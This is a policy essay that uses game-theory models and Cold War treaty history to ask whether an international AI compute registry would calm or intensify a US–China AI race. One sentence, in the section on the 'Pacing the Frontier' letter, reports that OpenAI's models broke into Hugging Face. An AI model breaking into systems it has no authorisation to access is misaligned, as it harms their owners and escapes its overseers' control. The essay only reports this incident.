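Higher stakes make an agreement harder to keep if they raise what a government could gain by breaking it, and easier to keep if they raise the harm that everyone would suffer without it. AI may raise both, since a government might hope that a secret training run would give it a military lead and also fear that a rushed run would cause an accident that harmed every country.

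### When cheating pays more

In the game with many rounds, participants keep an agreement if δ is at least g/(g + qb). With two participants, b was 0.5 and g was 0.25. The table raises only g.

| Gain from cheating (g) | δ needed if others notice every breach | If they notice half | If they notice 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

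At the original stakes, a registry that raised detection from half of all breaches to every breach would lead any government with a δ between 0.33 and 0.50 to comply. With g ten times larger, the same improvement would change the behavior only of governments with a δ between 0.83 and 0.91. A government with a δ of 0.7 could keep the low-stakes agreement when others notice half of all breaches, but would break the high-stakes one even if they noticed every breach.

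More frequent reports would still help. A δ of 0.7 for a year is 0.84 for six months, so this government would just about comply if reports came twice a year and revealed every breach. But that assumes six months of cheating brings half as much as a year, which may be wrong if a short head start is enough.

### When one breach could decide the race

The formula also assumes that the others can punish a government that cheats in a later round. Suppose a successful secret run gives the government a lasting lead worth 20 in total, whatever the others do afterwards. With b at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, keeping the agreement forever is worth only 5, so the government would break it, however likely the others were to find out later.

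The others could deter a cheat only if they could find the run before it finished and then stop it or catch up. If early discovery left the cheat with nothing, the chance of early discovery would have to be above 75 per cent, or above 90 per cent for a lead worth 50.

Annual reports would usually come too late for this. Quarterly lists of clusters would come sooner but would not show what the clusters were doing.

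### When everyone fears the same accident

Shared danger has the opposite effect. In the second version of the two-state game, a state got 5 by racing while the other held back and 4 if both held back. If each state that races has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that lowers each state's payoff by 20, racing alone is worth 5 − 2 = 3, less than the 4 from joint restraint.

If both states race, each gets about −1.8, while a state that holds back as the other races gets −2. A state therefore does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above 1/6. In the version of the game without accidents where racing alone gave a state 3, the threshold was 2/3. Even a rather doubtful report that the other state is holding back could be enough to make restraint the better choice, without any threat of punishment.

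The result depends on how likely governments think an accident is. A state that puts the chance at 4 per cent would expect a payoff of 4.2 from racing alone and would again be tempted to race. A registry doesn't collect information that would settle disagreements about the risk, so a shared scientific assessment could matter more than a count of chips.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice facing two countries. Each either pauses or accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a "winner's advantage" measures how much the first to succeed would gain over the other. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, because the risk of losing control of a very powerful AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. The 15 per cent is an assumption, and a government that rejected it could reach the opposite conclusion.

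### Racing out of fear

A state may race even if it has no wish to get ahead. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too and everyone ends up worse off. He argues that this is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition, since the same cluster can serve a hospital or an air force. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is much less clear.

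Jervis also argues that states cooperate more readily when they lose less by being let down. In the first version of the two-state game, a state that held back while the other raced got 0. If it lost 10 instead, it would hold back only if it put the probability of the other's restraint above 12/13, or 92 per cent. Starting from 1/2, a state would become that confident after reading the other's report only if a racing state would lie in its report less than one time in twelve, compared with one time in two before. A registry therefore needs much better outside evidence when the stakes are high, even if neither state wants to race.

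### Long horizons and hard bargaining

Governments must also agree on terms before compliance becomes an issue. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both bargaining and enforcement. Two states each prefer a different one of two possible deals, and they hold out until one gives in. They then carry out the deal in a repeated game, in which a breach goes unnoticed for a certain time.

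Suppose a deal gives each of two states 0.5 a year, each would lose 1 a year if cooperation collapsed, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If a cheater gains 2 a year, then under Fearon's formula cheating becomes worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for almost seven years. If a cheater gains 20 a year, the other state has to notice within about nine months to deter cheating.

States that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, but they also bargain harder, because they expect to live with the terms for longer. Suppose the better deal is worth 0.75 a year to a state, the worse one is worth 0.25, and having no agreement costs 1 a year. If neither state gives in at once, the formula gives an average delay of two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and ten years at 2 per cent. A higher cost of having no agreement shortens the delay. If that cost rose to 5 a year,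 the average delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from two years to about six months.

The model allows only two deals, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can choose among many compromises. His evidence comes from a few cases, including a 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely. Fearon reads this as a reason to hold out for better terms.

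This is an argument for giving a compute registry rules that expire. Governments would have less reason to fight over the definition of a cluster if it applied for three years rather than permanently. Short agreements are harder to enforce when members are tempted to break them, but there is less to enforce in a registry that imposes no restrictions.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests for about six years. They could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to Daley's article in War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. They also disagreed about how the inspectors would work. When the American diplomat Averell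 Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

Neither number came from a calculation. If fifty tremors a year had looked suspicious and one had been a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have found it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but Daley is right that each government was making a political judgement about how much doubt to accept.

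The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, and could resume their own if the other cheated. Fearon takes the treaty's limited scope as a sign that states bargain seriously only over what they think they can check. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. Similarly, if an agreement on compute covered large, visible clusters but left out what governments do with them, the uses it left out could continue.

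### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

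Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
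|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one cuts its safety until the weaker one would gain nothing by cutting its own. If the stronger team leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest when two teams learn that they are almost equally capable. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but they seldom win.

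Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but they note an exception. In one case, where enmity is moderate and the teams' skills differ little, full information is safer than private information. Their model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a model of a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they measure decisiveness with a number, m. When m is 2, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 55 per cent chance of winning. The chance rises to 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

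In the main example, with high enmity, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. Below that, states that learn they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners, and states that learn they are far apart compete less. Learning only one's own capability never makes the race safer. The risk also rises with enmity, and it is higher when the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's.

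The missile gap is one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' four historical cases. Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet figures might have prevented this build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned of its mistake in 1961, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the false estimate cannot explain the whole build-up. In the space race, by contrast, the United States sped up after the public launch of Sputnik showed that it was behind.

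### What if the racers can agree on limits?

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot make promises, but the results change if it can. For example, two teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues might know each other's capabilities and have a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without an agreement, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so disaster has a 60 per cent chance. The expected payoff is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.2 for the weaker one. If both agreed to full safety, the stronger team would win and get 1, and the weaker one would get 0.5.

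Both would be better off, and neither would need to hide its capability. However, the weaker team could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. The agreement would need a way to detect this, which a list of chips would not provide. If enmity were 1, the weaker team would get 0 with or without the agreement and would have no reason to sign.

The warning about information therefore applies mainly to races without agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research.

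In newer models, the racers can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, an accident could end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research. When it is high, they can, and racing regardless of safety is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either cooperation or racing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

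The economists then suppose that each company learns of the other's internal progress only after a delay. The delay makes no difference at low risk, where restraint fails anyway, or at high risk, where restraint holds however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, restraint holds only if the delay is short. With the profits and discount rate from one of their examples and a constant accident risk, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 allows restraint to hold with a delay about seven times as long. A higher shared risk can thus partly make up for slow reporting. The model assumes that both companies know how large the risk is, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

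Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging. Each company decides when to stop racing for good, and the other finds out after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster. If each company also has some doubt about whether the other would ever stop, shortening the delay can at first make things worse, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when the delay is shorter still.

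### When would a compute registry make a race worse?

The models suggest that a registry would be most dangerous late in a race where a small lead was likely to decide the result, if it showed that two bitter rivals were almost level and they had no prospect of agreeing on limits. A government might then cut short its safety tests because of a figure in the registry.

Published estimates give the United States about five times as much AI compute as China, so they don't show a close contest. If a registry confirmed a gap of this size, both countries might see less reason to hurry. If it revealed a large Chinese stock that nobody had counted, they could see more reason to hurry. A country with fewer chips and better algorithms could also be closer to the leader than its registered compute would indicate.

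What members report also matters. The two older models are about knowing who is ahead, and a yearly list of clusters would mostly show that. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, information helps because each company can see whether the other has sped up. Advance notice of large training runs would come closer to showing this. A registry therefore needs such notices more as the stakes rise, although they are harder to check than a list of clusters.

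### Why the leader has less to gain

Daley thinks that a promise to give advance notice of large training runs could suit both the United States and China if they expected to keep developing AI, if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy did good. But if a large lead could be decisive, the country behind would welcome the warning, while the leader would give away part of its advantage by providing it.

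The leader may also be able to hold out longer. In a version of Fearon's model where states are unsure of each other's costs, the state that loses less without an agreement tends to get its preferred terms. The United States might therefore demand more data from China than it supplies in return, or decline to join.

Each side could offer the other something besides data. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. American chip controls currently make such an exchange hard to imagine.

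A leader may still accept some reporting if it doubts that its lead will last. Notices would be more acceptable if they were required only for runs several times larger than any so far. This would reveal little about either country's current position, and both could sign before they knew who would reach the threshold first. The United States has more chips and would probably expect to reach it first, so it might still want something in return.

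## Can a weak registry grow stronger, or must its powers be binding from the start?

Some researchers would open a registry with few powers and add inspections and limits later. Others want binding limits first, because they expect a weak registry to falsely reassure governments. A third group would leave the work to existing regulators, and the current US government rejects international control altogether. Two older systems did grow stronger, but Europe's notices of military exercises took eleven years to do so and the IAEA's nuclear safeguards took forty.

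### Starting with reports

An inspector who counts 50,000 chips at a data centre learns little about compliance unless the owner has already declared how many it has. Years of reporting would give governments those declarations, officials who know the forms, and a record of who answers questions honestly. Governments can also accept reporting now, when few would accept inspections.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes two routes that start with limited powers. The first leads to an international AI agency in five phases. National AI institutes test the newest models, then set up ways to share data. Governments then agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Next, the agency monitors whether governments and companies keep to these safeguards, starting with whether companies have published what they promised. Finally, it tries out audits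 and inspections of data centres.

The second route leads to an agreement on advanced chips. Supplier countries would give each chip an identifier and record it in a registry, then add random audits, and later require security features in the chips. In the last phase, they would refuse large quantities of chips to countries that do not follow the agency's safeguards. Belfield expects this to take "years or decades". He thinks each step will create pressure for the next, because governments with strict rules will not want others to undercut them, and companies will prefer one set of rules to a dozen.

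Events since Belfield wrote in 2024 give him mixed support. The institutes did test new models, and their network runs joint tests. But the AI100 study found no progress from the summits, and President Trump revoked the American reporting rules that Belfield had hoped to build on.

MIRI wants a halt, but its draft treaty includes a staged route, which the researchers call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, the two governments open secure channels, report the location and size of their data centres to each other every year, and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty takes effect in the fourth. The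 last two stages cover safety research and, eventually, the careful development of superintelligence.

A compute registry would belong to the first two stages, which the two governments have hardly begun. The leaders' understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The incident channel they agreed on in September was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

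### Binding limits first

MIRI's researchers argue that a halt must begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would have to control everyone who could run the model as well as everyone who could train one, which would require more intrusive checks. Delay also spreads chips to more places and gives governments time to build secret sites. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore want a halt that covers every country and may last for decades.

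They also doubt that voluntary reports would reassure anyone, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Another danger is that governments would feel too reassured. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster, and the registry would expose such a cluster 30 per cent of the time. If the registry finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent, so a leader would be seriously mistaken to treat the clean report as proof that no hidden cluster exists.

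Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less drastic binding treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and any model above it, civilian or military, would have to pass audits during its development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China.

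This conditional pause should be easier to accept than a halt, because a developer that passes the audits can carry on. But it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature, and they quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Two institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a government could choose to believe the more convenient one. Agreeing on a compute threshold would not be easy either, because other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models above cutoffs that vary ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

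The biological weapons reports offer little support for the worry that governments would set up a weak body, claim to have dealt with the problem and lose interest. Members began sending the reports in 1987 and later spent seven years negotiating a protocol on inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

Both binding proposals also include early reporting. MIRI's researchers recommend that governments start tracking chips, set up hotlines and share the locations of large data centres now. Scholefield and colleagues want countries to impose reporting duties on cloud companies immediately. So the practical disagreement is mostly about whether governments should commit to the later steps when reporting begins.

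### Existing regulators, or no international control

Some researchers expect a treaty or a new institution to be out of reach for years. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals by Klein and Patrick, and by Roberts and others, to strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies, AI institutes and international organisations. Countries would join whichever parts suited them. This approach requires no ratification and relies on staff whom companies already trust. The British and American institutes, which had no international authority, persuaded OpenAI to fix flaws.

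National offices could exchange compute totals using the same form. The difficulty is China, which had no single official AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. A network of friendly regulators would give the United States good information about compute in Britain and Japan but very little about compute in China.

The US government's objection is more fundamental. In November 2026 President Trump said that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The strongest argument for this position is about consent, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but cannot remove an international secretariat. Supporters often recommend a weak registry because it could grow stronger, which gives opponents a good reason to reject it from the start.

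The United States does make agreements that leave it in control. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, who promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA). Those governments will probably want better records of chip shipments. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, so it would be hard to extend this kind of agreement to China.

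### How Europe went from notices to inspections

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give voluntary notice of large military manoeuvres in Europe. A surprise exercise can look like preparation for an attack, much as an unannounced training run might alarm a rival. The same states adopted far stricter rules in the Stockholm Document of 1986.

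| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometres wide | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory for exercises of 17,000 troops or more |
| Inspections | None | Within 36 hours of a request, with no right of refusal |

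The Stockholm Document was politically binding but was not a treaty, which shows that even a strong right of inspection does not need a treaty. Under the document, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

The Helsinki notices made some difference because they gave governments a rule to cite when another country broke it. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland that worried the West, the Soviet Union held an exercise of around 100,000 troops and left the number out of its notice. The United States called this a breach. The episode strengthened the case for more exact rules, and in 1983 governments agreed to start the Stockholm talks, whose mandate already called for verification.

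The talks began in January 1984 and made slow progress on inspections until Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, became Soviet leader in March 1985. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet armed forces announced in Stockholm that Moscow would accept inspections, and the conference finished within weeks. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk a year later.

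Eleven years of notices gave military staffs practice and gave negotiators a text to improve. But Gorbachev also accepted far more intrusive inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where there was no comparable history of routine notices. His change of policy therefore probably mattered more than the notices, although they helped diplomats turn that change into rules quickly.

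The stronger rules also had limits. In February 2022 Ukraine used a successor agreement to ask Russia to explain its troops near the border, but Russia gave no explanation before it invaded.

### Forty years of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA started with more formal power than a compute registry would have. Its 1956 founding statute provided for inspectors, but they could visit only where a state had agreed to safeguards, and at first they had little to inspect.

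| Year | Step | Years since founding | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The agency opens | 0 | An American plan to share civilian nuclear technology under supervision |
| 1961 | First safeguards rules, for small reactors | 4 | Suppliers wanted common checks on their exports |
| 1965 | Rules cover larger reactors | 8 | The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1963; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
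| 1971 | Model agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material | 14 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol gives access beyond declared sites | 40 | Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea |

The 1971 agreements, known as full-scope safeguards, required states without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial secrets, so the negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. These limits made the system acceptable but left a gap in inspections for more than twenty years.

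Until the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing missing, while Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme. The inspectors discovered the programme in 1991, part of it at the same complex they had been visiting. This is the best historical support for the worry about false assurance, because the inspections were accurate about what Iraq had declared, and other governments could easily have taken them as evidence about the whole country.

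North Korea added to the pressure for stronger inspections. In 1992 the agency's samples did not match the government's account of its plutonium, and in 1993 the government refused a special inspection. That year the agency began a reform programme that it hoped to finish in two years, but it took until 1997. The resulting Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice and the right to take environmental samples. More than 140 states have accepted it, but Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it.

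Earlier routine helped here too, because the agency's trained inspectors, laboratories and decades of records allowed it to explain exactly what it had missed. But routine alone did not improve the old rules, which stayed much the same for twenty years until a crisis exposed their weaknesses. Reform then took another six years.

Neither case involved a weak secretariat that gained inspection powers by doing its job well. The European notices had no secretariat, and the IAEA's statute provided for inspectors from the beginning. The arms, biological and space registers, whose offices were more like the proposed compute secretariat, never gained such powers.

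### How does this compare with the pace of AI?

If a compute registry opened in 2028 and grew at the European pace, it would gain compulsory inspections in 2039. At the nuclear pace, it would reach something like full-scope safeguards in 2042 and an Additional Protocol in 2068.

Dangerous AI could arrive much sooner. In 2025 MIRI's researchers cited independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The compute needed to train a given model is also falling. If it kept falling threefold a year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 6 × 10²⁰ after eleven years, and sixteen H100s could train it in little more than a day. The trend is unlikely to hold exactly for that long, but if it held for even half that time, the first inspectors would have to look for clusters much smaller than those in the original registry.

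Many people in the industry share the concern about timing. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

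The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the number of signatures as 1,224 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the congressman's statement backing the letter.

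The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

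The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology want the option of limits, but weaker evidence that governments will create that option. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, although senior people signed at a higher rate. Companies may also like a rule that slows their rivals. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for understating the danger and implying that security measures and oversight could handle it.

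The statement did not specify which tools to build, and a registry would be only one of them. Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted stronger transparency at home first, including about training runs and companies' internal use of unreleased models, and then a way to verify an international agreement. A registry of clusters would help verify an agreement, but it would miss much of what Wolfe wants companies to disclose.

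In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on AI companies to negotiate their own pacing framework, with third parties verifying it, because AI would probably outpace government action. Companies could agree on a framework sooner than governments could, though Geoff Penington of OpenAI warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise competition-law problems. The slowdown would also need Chinese developers to take part.

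### What could shorten the time?

Governments can act quickly after an accident if someone has already written the rules. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the disaster. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that required early notice of nuclear accidents. The IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before, so the negotiators had a text to work from.

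The convention required only notices, which are easier to agree on than inspections. Crises also tend to produce rules aimed at the problem that caused them. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme led to wider access for inspectors, and Chernobyl led to requirements to report accidents. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since the clearest diplomatic result so far is the planned US–China channel for AI incidents. Discovering a large secret cluster would do more to strengthen a compute registry, but governments cannot plan for such a discovery, and by then the owner might have finished its training run.

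A change of leadership could help, as it did in Stockholm, and the next American president takes office in January 2029. But a new leader could also set the effort back, as President Trump did when he revoked his predecessor's order.

Governments can control how well they prepare for a stronger registry. In 1976 a disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work on exchanging earthquake data. The group ran international trials long before governments began negotiating a complete nuclear test ban in 1994. They finished the text in 1996, and the treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty has never entered into force. Governments could pay for similar trials for compute, testing reporting forms, chip identifiers and managed visits at a few volunteer data centres in each country.

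Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a political opening, which makes the average wait five years, and that an opening lasts two years. A six-year negotiation, like the one after Iraq, would finish too late. A six-month negotiation, possible because the text and equipment were ready, would finish in time. Preparation would therefore allow governments to use the opening, though it would not bring it any sooner.

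Members could also write a right of inspection into the founding text and leave it inactive until a fixed event, such as a gap of 10,000 chips that a government fails to explain within 90 days. The registry would then share the IAEA's early advantage of having inspectors in its statute, and governments would know in advance what they were agreeing to. But the United States and China might refuse to sign a text with such a clause, even if they never expected to use it.

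A milder clause would require members to vote on new powers at regular intervals. The MIRI draft requires a review conference every three years, while the nuclear and biological weapons treaties hold theirs every five. Frequent reviews would give negotiators a deadline, though members of the biological weapons treaty have held review conferences for decades without agreeing on inspections.

The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 may be an early chance to start. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could get the incident channel working and agree to test a common form for reporting clusters.
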